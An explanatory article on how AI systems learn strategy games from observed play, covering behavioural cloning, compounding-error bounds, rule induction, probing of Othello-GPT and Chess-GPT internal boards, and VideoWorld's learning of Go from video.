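# How an AI can learn a strategy game by watching others play

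## What it means to learn a game by watching

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of others using it. In board games such as chess, Go and Othello, the program (the learner) receives games played by others (the demonstrators), who can be people or programs, and uses them to develop its own way of choosing moves. The learner does not have to be told the rules or what the players were trying to achieve.

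People sometimes learn this way too. The best-known story is about José Raúl Capablanca, the Cuban who was world chess champion from 1921 to 1927. He told it in an October 1916 article in Munsey's Magazine, which the chess historian Edward Winter reprints in *Capablanca*. He wrote that he had just turned four when he wandered into his father's quarters at Morro Castle in Havana and found him playing chess with a fellow officer. Neither man spoke, but by the end of the game the boy felt sure that he knew how the pieces moved. During a second game he looked for the principles behind the moves and compared the game to a battle, which came easily because he spent his days listening to soldiers' stories. He also saw his father make an illegal knight move that the opponent missed. When he pointed this out afterwards, his father doubted him, so the two played a game, and the boy won.

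All of this comes from Capablanca himself, who wrote it at 27 about an afternoon 23 years earlier. The Spectator's 1920 review of his book *My Chess Career* also relies on his word for the win, reporting that he "tells us" he beat his father before he was five. According to a chess writer's biographical page, *Jose Raul Capablanca (1888-1942)* (2020), he watched for three days before he caught an illegal move. One commenter in a forum thread, *Could an AI figure out the rules of chess from games?*, doubts that he only watched, because casual players talk, and a remark like "you've moved into check from the bishop" reveals a rule. Another replies that illegal moves are rare in slow games. Capablanca also called his father a poor player, so beating him didn't require strong play.

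### What the learner sees

Besides the rules, a builder can withhold from the learner the aim of the game, the result of each game, the players' reasons, and any judgement of whether a move was good. In the most extreme case, the builder doesn't even tell the learner which move a player made.

Real game records often contain some of this information. Games from Lichess, an open-source online chess platform, can come with clock times, evaluations embedded as comments, and the players' chat. *StudentSim* (2026), a project that trains language models to simulate students, discards all of that but adds engine analysis of every position. The engine, a program built to play as strongly as possible (such as Stockfish for chess), supplies the best moves and a measure of how much worse the played move was than the best one. A learner with that information is doing more than watching, because the evaluations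 come from a far stronger player than the two in the game.

What the learner observes of the play itself comes in three kinds: move records, positions only, and video.

A move record is a list of moves in order. Chess players usually store games in PGN, a standard text format. Another notation, UCI, represents each move by its starting and target squares, so "d3c4" means that a piece moved from d3 to c4, but doesn't specify which piece. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, the learner sees every move but never the board, which it must reconstruct from the moves. The full state of a chess game also includes whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, and whether an en passant capture is available. These details can be worked out from the complete list of moves, but not from a photograph of the pieces.

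A builder who knows the rules can replay the list on a board and give the learner each position together with the move that followed. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls such pairs demonstrations and treats them as the original form of the method. With these pairs, the learner doesn't have to reconstruct the positions itself, but it also receives some knowledge of the rules, because the builder applied them to produce the pairs.

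A learner given only positions has to infer the moves. Inferring actions is a serious obstacle for a robot, because different motor commands can end in the same pose. In a board game, two successive positions nearly always reveal the move between them, though some moves take more work to infer. Castling moves two pieces at once, an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square where no piece has landed, and a single stone in Go can capture a whole group.

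Imitation from positions or video without the moves is usually called learning from observation only. A learner given video sees the game as Capablanca did, and must first find the board in the picture. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives YouTube gameplay and sports broadcasts as typical material, which is plentiful but has no record of the players' actions. One way to handle the missing actions is to use an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that led from one observation to the next. The learner then copies the estimated actions. Another way is to train first on a large amount of unlabelled footage, then on a small number of demonstrations that include the actions.

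### Copying as prediction

A policy is a rule that gives each possible move a probability in a given position. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the move that a demonstrator made in each recorded position. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents it as ordinary supervised learning, with the position as the question and the demonstrator's move as the correct answer. The error on one position is the cross-entropy loss:

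loss = −ln π(a | s)

Here s is the position, a is the move the demonstrator played, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigned to that move.

Suppose both sides in a chess game have advanced the king's pawn two squares, and White is to move. The policy gives 60% to developing the king's knight, 15% to developing the queen's knight, and 5% to pushing the f-pawn (the King's Gambit), and spreads the rest over other moves. The loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, if the recorded move is the king's knight, and −ln 0.05, or 3.00, if it is the gambit. Training averages the loss over a batch of positions, shifts the numbers inside the network slightly to lower that average, and repeats with the next batch.

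Suppose that ten recorded games reach this position, and that White plays the king's knight in seven of them, the queen's knight in two and the gambit in one. A policy with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has an average loss of 0.80. A policy that favours the king's knight more strongly, at 90%, 5% and 5%, averages 0.97. No assignment of probabilities has a lower average loss than the actual frequencies, and the loss doesn't depend on who won the games. Training therefore pulls the policy towards the habits of the demonstrators as a group, including their bad ones.

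To play, the program uses these probabilities to choose a move. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses. At a temperature of 1, the program follows its learned probabilities, and at lower values it chooses the most likely moves more often. Behavioural cloning by itself does not use search, which means working out possible continuations before moving, or self-play, in which a system plays against itself and learns from the results.

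### Measuring playing strength

Whether a copy plays as well as the original is a question about results, and chess players measure results with Elo ratings. The difference d between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points that the higher-rated player will take, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so the stronger player should take about 1/(1 + 0.316), or 76%, of the points in their games. With a lead of 400, the expected share is about 91%.

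The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every player in a pool would not change its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of opponents that produced it. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates tournament games that people play in person. Lichess rates online games, keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play, and calculates them with a different system, Glicko-2. Engine testers rate programs by their games against other programs. A 2000 on one of these lists is therefore not equivalent to a 2000 on another. Players who compete in two pools make a rough conversion possible, but it holds only for similar players at the speeds they played. A program may also do much better against other programs than against people, or the reverse.

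This problem affects current systems that learn by watching. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess networks that play without search, reports that the labels for such networks' strength are based on online blitz games (a few minutes per player) or engine pools. The only exception it finds is a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Five games give only a rough estimate of strength, since a score of four out of five corresponds to a rating lead of about 240 points and three out of five to about 70.

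### Why a good predictor can play badly

A policy may predict the demonstrators' moves well and still lose its games. It learns from positions the demonstrators reached, but when it plays, its own moves help determine which positions arise. One uncharacteristic move can lead to a position that no demonstrator would have reached. The policy has had few similar positions to learn from, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the positions it knows. Santana uses the standard name, covariate shift, for this mismatch between the positions in training and those in play.

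A chess learner has to generalise to positions it has not seen demonstrated, even when it makes no mistakes. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individual chess players, observes that many imitation methods need the learner to be in the same state as the demonstrator or a similar one, which can't be guaranteed in chess beyond the early game.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much a learner's departures from the demonstrator's choices can hurt its play. Suppose a game has T decisions, each carrying a penalty of at most 1, and the learner departs from the demonstrator's choice at a rate of ε in positions the demonstrator reached. The learner's expected total penalty is then at most the demonstrator's plus T²ε. The bound includes the square of T because an error can occur at any of the T decisions and, in the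 worst case, spoil every decision after it.

In a 40-move game with a 1% error rate, isolated mistakes would average 0.4 per game, whereas the bound allows 16. Some of this gap can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier sequence-prediction example in which the program trains on correct previous outputs and must then rely on its own. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. For the same 40 steps and 1% error rate, this is about 6.4, sixteen times the figure for isolated mistakes.

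Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the demonstrator's games. Then it plays, and the demonstrator says what it would have done in each position the learner reached. The learner trains again on the old data and these answers combined, and the cycle repeats. In the original tests, on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger led to fewer failed laps and longer runs than plain behavioural cloning.

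DAgger helps more when mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the total cost of a policy with error rate ε on its own positions is at most uTε higher than the demonstrator's. A kart that drifts towards the edge of the track can steer back, so u is small. A chess player who has given away the queen may lose even if the demonstrator takes over, so u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with the square of T again. DAgger also requires more than watching, because the demonstrator has to correct the learner's moves in the learner's own positions. An engine can do this as often as needed, but the players in an archive of old games cannot.

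Later theory makes the T² bound look too pessimistic in some settings. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) restates a 2024 analysis of policies trained with the cross-entropy loss. In what follows, H is the length of the game, n is the number of recorded games, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with. If the demonstrator always plays the same move in the same position, the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of H·log|Π|/n. If the demonstrator's moves vary, the bound is of the order of H·√(log|Π|/n). Both bounds grow in proportion to the game's length rather than its square. Halving the bound takes twice as many games from a consistent demonstrator, but four times as many from one who varies, as human players do.

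These results assume that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, which may be the assumption that matters most. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of behavioural cloning grew strongly with the length of the task when the learner could not fully represent the expert. Earlier experiments without this limitation had found little such growth. The paper tentatively concludes that the limitation, more than any shortage of data, may be what makes errors compound. An obvious example in chess is a learner that does not search imitating a demonstrator that does. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes how a network trained on games played with search drifts into a different set of positions when it plays without search.

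Errors can be much worse in robotics. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a policy that looks only at the current state can grow as 2^H. Board games probably avoid one cause of this growth, because a move either matches the demonstrator's or does not, whereas a robot arm can be slightly misplaced and carry that error into the next step.

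### The expected ceiling

The bounds all concern how far the learner will fall below the demonstrator, which can lead readers to expect that a copier can at best equal the players it copies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis discuss this as a common point of confusion and answer that an imitating agent is not generally meant to outperform its expert. The exceptions they list add another mechanism to the copying. The cross-entropy loss seems to support them, because it is lowest when the policy matches the demonstrators' own probabilities, and a perfect copy of a player rated 1500 would also be rated 1500.

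The expectation is less definite when there are many demonstrators of unequal strength. It could mean that the learner will play at about the group's average level, or only that it will never play better than the group's best player. A learner that plays well above the average but no better than the best player would disprove the first version but not the second.

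## Learning the rules from move records alone: Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT

A learner has to make legal moves before it can play as well as its demonstrators. In the earlier approach, a program works out the rules and writes them down. In the later one, researchers train a network to predict moves until it almost never predicts an illegal one, then examine the network for signs of the rules.

### Programs that write the rules down

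*Learning Physically-Instantiated Game Play Through Visual Observation* (Barbu, Narayanaswamy and Siskind, 2010) described a robot that learned tic-tac-toe, hexapawn and four variants of hexapawn on a 3×3 board. In hexapawn, each side has three pawns and wins by getting one across the board or by leaving the opponent without a move. The robot's arm played both sides using rules its builders had supplied, while a separate learning program without those rules took a picture after every move. Six matches were almost always enough to learn tic-tac-toe, and ten were enough for each of the other games.

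The demonstrators chose their moves at random. Good players would have been worse teachers, because they avoid many of the situations that reveal the rules. Even random play can miss a rule, though. In hexapawn, a player with no legal move loses, and this ending was likely to appear in a sample of ten games but not in one of six. After every move, the learner also received the outcome, which could be that the game was not yet over.

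So few games were enough because the builders had supplied much of the knowledge. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples with the help of background facts. Those facts covered the rows and columns of the board, which player owned which pieces, how to add or subtract one, what "forward" and "sideways" mean, when three squares lie in a line, and the principle that squares a move doesn't touch stay the same. Because the program already had the concept of a line, it needed to learn little more to find the winning rule of tic-tac-toe. Barbu and colleagues only wanted the program to play legally, and the learned rules contained no advice on which move to choose.

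Kaiser (2012), in *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity*, limited his program's built-in knowledge of the games to rows, columns, diagonals and the kinds of pieces. To learn when a game is won, the program is given winning and non-winning positions and looks for the simplest logical formula that is true of all the winning positions and none of the others. For Breakthrough, where players race to get a pawn to the far side of the board, he gave it one winning position and the same position without the winning pawn. The formula it returned amounts to "a white piece stands on a square with no square beyond it".

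Learning Breakthrough took five videos and learning Connect Four took 25, with around two minutes of footage per game. Four of the Connect Four videos showed illegal moves, such as a disc placed above an empty square. Kaiser labelled these as illegal, which is more help than an ordinary spectator gets. He then gave the learned rules to Toss, a program that can play any game once it has the rules. Toss played exactly as well with the learned rules as with hand-written ones, so its playing strength came from the program rather than from the players in the videos.

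*Learning Rules of Simplified Boardgames by Observing* (Björnsson, 2012) describes a program that uses move records to learn how pieces move. It builds a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted steps between them, for each type of piece. For a rook moving forwards, one step goes onto an empty square and can repeat, while another captures an enemy piece and ends the move. The program starts with an automaton that accepts exactly the recorded moves, then merges states, keeping any smaller version that still agrees with the records. Once the records contain rook slides of one, two and three squares, merging states can create a loop that also covers longer slides.

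When the records listed every legal move in each position, Björnsson's program could learn all the pieces he tried from 50 games of random play. When they listed only the move played, as ordinary game records do, he used 1,000 games, and the program learned the chess pieces but not the checkers piece. A pawn needed at most five games to produce sufficiently varied data, while a queen could need more than 400 because long diagonal slides that end in a capture are rare.

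Björnsson's version of chess had no castling, no en passant, no double pawn step and no rule against leaving the king in check. His automata could not express such rules, and a program that writes its rules in a fixed language cannot learn a rule that the language cannot express. But anyone can read the rules it learns and compare them with the rule book.

### A network that receives only move lists

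A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. If the text is a list of moves, this is behavioural cloning without the board positions that a chess policy would normally receive. Toshniwal and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained such networks on chess games from the Millionbase database. With a notation such as UCI, a researcher can give the network only a move's start square and check whether it predicts an end square that the piece there could reach. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, concludes that the networks track the board when they are trained on enough games. When games are scarce, giving the network information about the board during training helps.

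These tests used only the network's answers, but Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network in *Emergent World Representations*. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times after it is placed, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

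Li and colleagues trained their network, Othello-GPT, separately on two collections of games. The "synthetic" collection had 20 million training games of random legal moves. The "championship" collection had about 140,000 games between people, and they used 80% of these for training. Othello-GPT treats each of the 60 playable squares as a word and each game as a sentence. It starts with random internal numbers and no information about which squares are neighbours, how discs change colour, or even that there is a board.

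When a network is trained on random games, any legal move could come next, so it gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over all the legal moves and giving none to the rest. To predict well, it therefore has to learn which moves are legal.

After training on the synthetic games, Othello-GPT ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of positions from games it had not seen, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the others. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Some positions in the test games could also arise from the remaining openings, but the network receives only moves, and it had not seen these sequences in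 training, so it could not have memorised them.

### Finding the board inside the network

Othello-GPT has eight layers. For every move in the record, each layer produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations, which also depends on the lists for earlier moves. Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the activations represented the state of the board. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to predict some fact, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. The researchers know the correct answer because they can replay the game.

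A linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong for the synthetic network and 9.4% for the championship network. When Li and colleagues applied the same type of probe to a network with random weights, it got over 25% wrong. A probe is itself trained, so it might learn to work out the board from any trace of the moves, but the large gap suggests that most of this computation happens in Othello-GPT.

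A probe can, however, find information that the network doesn't use. To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the internal board and recorded what happened to the predicted moves. Suppose the game so far has left a white disc on square E6. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. The researchers did not change the list of moves given to the network. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the middle of the network to the end, because otherwise later layers drew on unaltered information and partly restored the original disc.

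They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Predictions from the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12.

In another thousand cases, no legal game could have reached the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are strong evidence that the model wasn't relying on stored responses to familiar positions, because no training game could have contained these boards.

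### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probe had failed because Li and colleagues trained it to predict the wrong property of each square. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right for up to 99.6% of squares.

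This way of recording the board suits Othello, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once "black" and "white" become "mine" and "theirs". It also explains the earlier failure, because a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. A probe for black would have to switch between detecting "mine" and detecting "theirs" with every move, which a weighted sum cannot do.

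Each linear probe gives a direction in the activations that stands for "mine", "theirs" or "empty". Nanda and colleagues changed a square in the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as with the more complicated method, and erasing a disc left 0.02 errors per position.

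They also worked out part of how the network builds its representation of the board. A square in Othello is occupied once its name appears in the record, and the first layer passes this information along. After that layer, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some components draw only on the current player's earlier moves, and others only on the opponent's. The activations also encode which discs the latest move turned over.

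### Chess-GPT

The championship version of Othello-GPT made far more illegal moves than the synthetic one, and Li and colleagues' probes recovered the board state from it less accurately. These results left open whether a network needs millions of artificial games to represent the board accurately, or whether there were too few human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected there were too few games and turned to chess, where human games are plentiful. He took 16 million from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello championship sources.

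His network, Chess-GPT, has two versions, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 16 layers and 50 million. It reads PGN one character at a time and predicts the next from a set of 32 characters, so it has to learn how to write a move as well as which moves are possible. The larger version made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and the smaller one 99.6%. Karvonen checked 100 of Chess-GPT's games for copying and found that by the tenth turn, none matched any game in the training data.

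The chess probe classifies each square as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour. Karvonen adopted the "mine" and "theirs" scheme, trained linear probes on 10,000 games that the network had not been trained on, and tested them on another 10,000. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, which is about one error in every four positions. A probe on an untrained network was right for about 75% of squares.

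Karvonen also tested whether the network used this internal board. In 5,000 positions, he found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the signal for that piece from the activations, leaving the move record unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it tried to move the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The effect was less clean than in Othello. In one position he shows, erasing a pawn from the internal board also blurred the other pawns.

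The championship network left open whether a network can learn from human games to represent the board accurately and use that representation. The probe and the edit together show that it can, provided there are a great many games.

### Playing legally and playing well

The synthetic version of Othello-GPT tracks the board and almost always makes legal moves, but it has learned nothing about winning. It was trained on games played at random, so even a perfect imitation would choose randomly among the legal moves. The championship version was trained on games between players who were trying to win, but it makes far more illegal moves. Li and colleagues compared the two by changing one square at a time in each network's internal board and measuring how much the probability of its preferred move fell. In the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the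 move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the championship version, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

Chess-GPT's playing strength is easier to measure. The larger version scored 64% against Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, which would put the network around 1400. He stopped games after 90 turns because the network's input is limited to 1,023 characters, and gave the win to any side that Stockfish evaluated as more than a pawn ahead. The average player in the training data had a Lichess rating of 1690. The two ratings come from different pools, so the gap is only approximate, but Karvonen also considers the network weaker than the average player it learned from.

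Human games, unlike random ones, reflect differences in skill, and a network can predict a move better if it can tell how good the player is. Chess-GPT was trained without player ratings, but Karvonen trained a probe on its activations from turns 25 to 35 to separate games in which White was rated below 1550 from games in which White was rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. When he used a probe to predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Even the untrained network's error was fairly small because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is rarely far off.

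He then changed the skill signal. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added or subtracted a multiple of the difference while the network played. He kept the change small enough for more than 98% of moves to remain legal. These are the larger network's scores against the lowest level of Stockfish, over 5,000 games in each setting:

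| Start of the game | No change | Skill signal raised | Skill signal lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The unedited network's score in normal games differs from the earlier 64% because Karvonen limited Stockfish's search in another way. With the signal lowered, the network played badly and lost most of its games, but it still followed the rules.

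The games that began with 20 random moves also test the network on unusual positions, and it did much worse in them. Raising the skill signal recovered about half of the lost score, so unfamiliar positions alone do not explain the drop. Karvonen suggests that the network treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicted weak moves. His skill probe supports this, as it classed 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Part of the drop therefore came from imitating weak players, and the score in these games understates what the network can do.

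### Does the network hold a coherent set of rules?

A network could make legal moves nearly all the time by combining many shortcuts that each work in some positions. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that good performance on a task is poor evidence that a network has a coherent world model. One network they studied gave successful directions for taxi rides, but the street map implied by its directions was incoherent, and it became unreliable when the route required detours.

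Their method treats a game as a finite automaton, the same type of object that Björnsson's program built for each piece, and tests whether a network behaves like the correct automaton for that game. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the tests as requiring the network to treat histories that lead to the same state as the same, and to distinguish between histories that leave different possibilities open.

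Chess has simple examples of both. White can advance the queen's pawn and then the c-pawn, or the reverse, and reach the same position if Black's replies are the same. A network that has learned the rules should allow the same continuations after either order. Two other games may reach the same arrangement of pieces even though White's king has moved and returned in only one of them. White can then castle only in the game where the king never moved, and the network should distinguish the two games. A test of whether the move the network ranks highest is legal could miss a failure in either case.

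Nanda and colleagues found direct evidence that Othello-GPT uses shortcuts. They compared the number of layers the network needed to get the whole board right with the number it needed to get the legal moves right. If it always worked out moves from the board, it would get the board right first. From about move 30, the midpoint of a game, it sometimes got the legal moves right first, and this became more common towards the end. Its accuracy on the board also fell late in the game. One possible reason is that when few squares remain empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network can do well without knowing who owns every disc.

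The network still used its internal board alongside these shortcuts. When Nanda and colleagues edited that board in late positions, the predicted moves changed to match, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a quick estimate in early layers and uses the board to refine it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that describes Othello-GPT's model of the game as fragmented, which is consistent with the network using both the board and shortcuts.

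A network can contain information about the board without using it to choose moves, so probe accuracy alone does not show that the network uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports on smaller versions of Othello-GPT, including one with a single layer. A linear probe could read the board from the single-layer network about as well as from the first layer of a larger one, but editing this representation of the board did not change the network's moves in the expected way. A four-layer network did use its representation of the board.

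Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the view that these networks form an internal representation of the board. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They then matched the models' internal features to the game with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. The features were also very similar across models. These results weaken the suspicion that the board representation comes from the probe, which learns from labelled boards. They are less relevant to Vafa and colleagues' objection, because a network can represent nearly every square correctly and still treat two move sequences that lead to the same position differently.

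The editing experiments are better evidence for the defenders. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take them to show that the internal board causally determines the moves. That is a fair reading for most of an Othello game, but the endgame results suggest that the board then contributes to the moves rather than determining them. The edits also test only the next move on boards that differ from the original by a single square, which is a narrower test than checking consistency over every possible continuation.

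This disagreement is possible despite low error rates because those rates are averages. If the network's first choice is illegal in 0.01% of positions, it makes about one such error in every 170 games of Othello. The average doesn't show whether these errors are scattered at random or concentrated in a type of position that the network consistently gets wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* looks for such errors with adversarial sequences, lists of moves chosen to lead the network into a mistake. If even one legal game leads the network to choose an illegal move, it has not learned the rules completely, however rare that game is in ordinary play.

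## Learning Go from video: VideoWorld

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT received the name of every move, while a learner that watches video receives only a series of pictures. It must work out that stones appear one at a time, where they may go, and which legal move a good player would make next. *VideoWorld* (2025), by Ren, Wei and colleagues at ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Beijing Jiaotong University, tested whether a network could learn Go this way, with no written rules and no reward for winning.

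Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. A group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty points next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Ren and colleagues used a 9×9 board, which has 81 points instead of the usual 361.

### Who played the games

Ren and colleagues made the videos by drawing a picture of each position in ten million game records, so every video is a sequence of plain board diagrams. In 3.2 million of the games, the Go engine KataGo played against itself. The rest were human games from the website OGS. The number of human games is 7.8 million in the paper's text but 6.8 million in its breakdown of the data, and only the second figure brings the total to ten million. The records contain about 400 million different positions.

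For the human games, the team replaced the person's move in each position with the one KataGo chose as best, so all the demonstrated moves came from KataGo. This probably helps with covariate shift, because the learner can see how a strong player handles positions that strong players rarely get into. DAgger collects similar data from the learner's own games.

A small version of the network chose KataGo's best move in 34.8% of test positions after training on the original human moves, and in 75.7% after training on KataGo's moves for the same games. Some of this gap is inevitable, since even a perfect copy of the human players would often choose different moves from KataGo. Ren and colleagues attribute the poor result from human moves to the players' mixed skill.

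### From a picture to a move

A network called an encoder compresses each picture into a 4×4 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000. A matching decoder can turn these 16 tokens back into a picture. The team trained the encoder to keep the information the decoder needs to rebuild the picture, then left the encoder unchanged.

A second network, a transformer of the type used in language models, learns to predict the tokens of the next frame from those of earlier frames. In symbols, it learns

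ρ(x₍t+1₎ | x₁, …, x₍t₎)

which is the probability of each possible next frame, given the frames so far. The training loss is cross-entropy, as in behavioural cloning. Two successive frames differ only by a new stone and any stones it captured, so a probability for each next frame amounts to a probability for each move. The network has a policy even though nobody has told it what a move is.

To play against an opponent, the system must convert the predicted picture into a move. A separately trained inverse dynamics model does this by comparing the current frame with the predicted one. This small network needs examples with labelled moves, so the complete system still depends on some labels. But the labels only train it to identify the move that the video network has already selected.

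With 300 million parameters, this basic design made legal moves 99.6% of the time but chose KataGo's best move in only 58.9% of test positions. A network of the same size that received the moves as symbols reached 87.2%. Ren and colleagues blame the difference on how video represents a move. A game record represents a move with a few tokens, whereas a video frame uses many more, most of which describe parts of the board that haven't changed.

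### A compact code for changes

VideoWorld uses a latent dynamics model, a network that compresses the changes between frames into short codes. For Go, it takes one frame and the five that follow, and produces five codes. The first code describes the change after one move, the second the change after two moves, and so on. A decoder then rebuilds the later frames from the original frame and the codes, and training reduces the squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and the real ones. Each code must come from a fixed vocabulary, which prevents the model from copying a later frame into it.

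The transformer then learns to predict both these codes and the next frame. With the codes, the 300-million-parameter network chose KataGo's best move in 88.1% of positions, slightly more often than the network that received symbols.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the codes let the network plan ahead. The codes for later steps include the opponent's replies, and these predicted replies matched KataGo's best move 74.3% of the time. But their other tests, on a 50-million-parameter network, suggest that looking ahead helps only a little. This network chose the best move in 44.3% of positions without codes, 77.0% with a code for just the next move, and 80.9% with codes for five moves. Most of the improvement therefore came from describing the next move more compactly.

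The team also replaced individual codes with random ones. A random first code reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 42.1%, but a random second code reduced it only to 76.6%, and a random third code to 80.6%. The network can predict several moves ahead, but its choice of move depends very little on the later predictions. It also doesn't search, because it never compares the results of different moves.

### How well it played

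Ren and colleagues measured playing strength with a tournament among eight programs. Three were versions of KataGo set to play at human ranks of 1-dan, 5-dan and 9-dan (a higher dan is stronger). Each pair of programs played 400 games, for a total of 11,200. The team calculated Elo ratings from the results, fixing the 9-dan version at 2700.

| Program | Legal moves | KataGo's best move chosen | Elo rating |
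|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 9-dan | 100% | 100% (the reference) | 2700 (fixed) |
| VideoWorld, 300 million parameters | 99.7% | 88.1% | 2317 |
| Network given moves as symbols | 99.8% | 87.2% | 2308 |
| KataGo, 5-dan | 100% | 83.7% | 2253 |
| VideoWorld, 150 million parameters | 99.7% | 86.7% | 2218 |
| VideoWorld, 50 million parameters | 99.5% | 80.9% | 2093 |
| KataGo, 1-dan | 100% | 64.5% | 2019 |
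| Video network without the codes | 99.6% | 58.9% | 1998 |

The largest VideoWorld network and the network given symbols differ by nine points, which is within the margin of error. Once the VideoWorld network had a compact way to represent changes, learning from pictures instead of symbols did not measurably weaken its play.

Memorised positions can't explain these results. In the supplement to *VideoWorld*, the team compared positions from 400 games between its network and the 9-dan KataGo with those in the training data. The share that also appeared in training fell steeply as the games went on and reached zero by move 30.

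Most empty points in a Go position are legal moves, so a network that had only learned to avoid occupied points would also have a high share of legal moves. That share is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the network mastered the rules of Go, including the ban on suicide and the ko rule, which stops a player from immediately recapturing a stone in a way that repeats the previous position. As with Othello-GPT, the few illegal moves could be concentrated in one type of position, here the rare ones where ko or suicide matters.

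### The 5-dan claim

*VideoWorld* states in its abstract that the network reached "a 5-dan professional level". In the tournament, which included no human players, the network finished 64 rating points above the 5-dan version of KataGo. By the Elo formula, it should score about 59% against that version and about 10% against the 9-dan version.

The word "professional" is hard to justify. Go has separate dan ranks for amateurs and professionals, and even a 1-dan professional is a very strong player. Yet Ren and colleagues say their 1-dan opponent represents players with a foundational understanding of the game, which fits an amateur rank. Players also usually earn their ranks on the 19×19 board, so a result on the 9×9 board doesn't show how the network would rank on the larger one.

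The opponents' rank labels may also be inexact. Ren and colleagues describe the opponents as official KataGo models calibrated to human skill. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network that can imitate players of different ranks, trained to predict moves in a large number of human games. The release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, warn that without search this network predicts high-dan players' moves less accurately, because those players read ahead. The notes also recommend a different network for the strongest play on 9×9 boards. If Ren and colleagues used the human-style network, their 5-dan opponent was an imitation of human 5-dan players.

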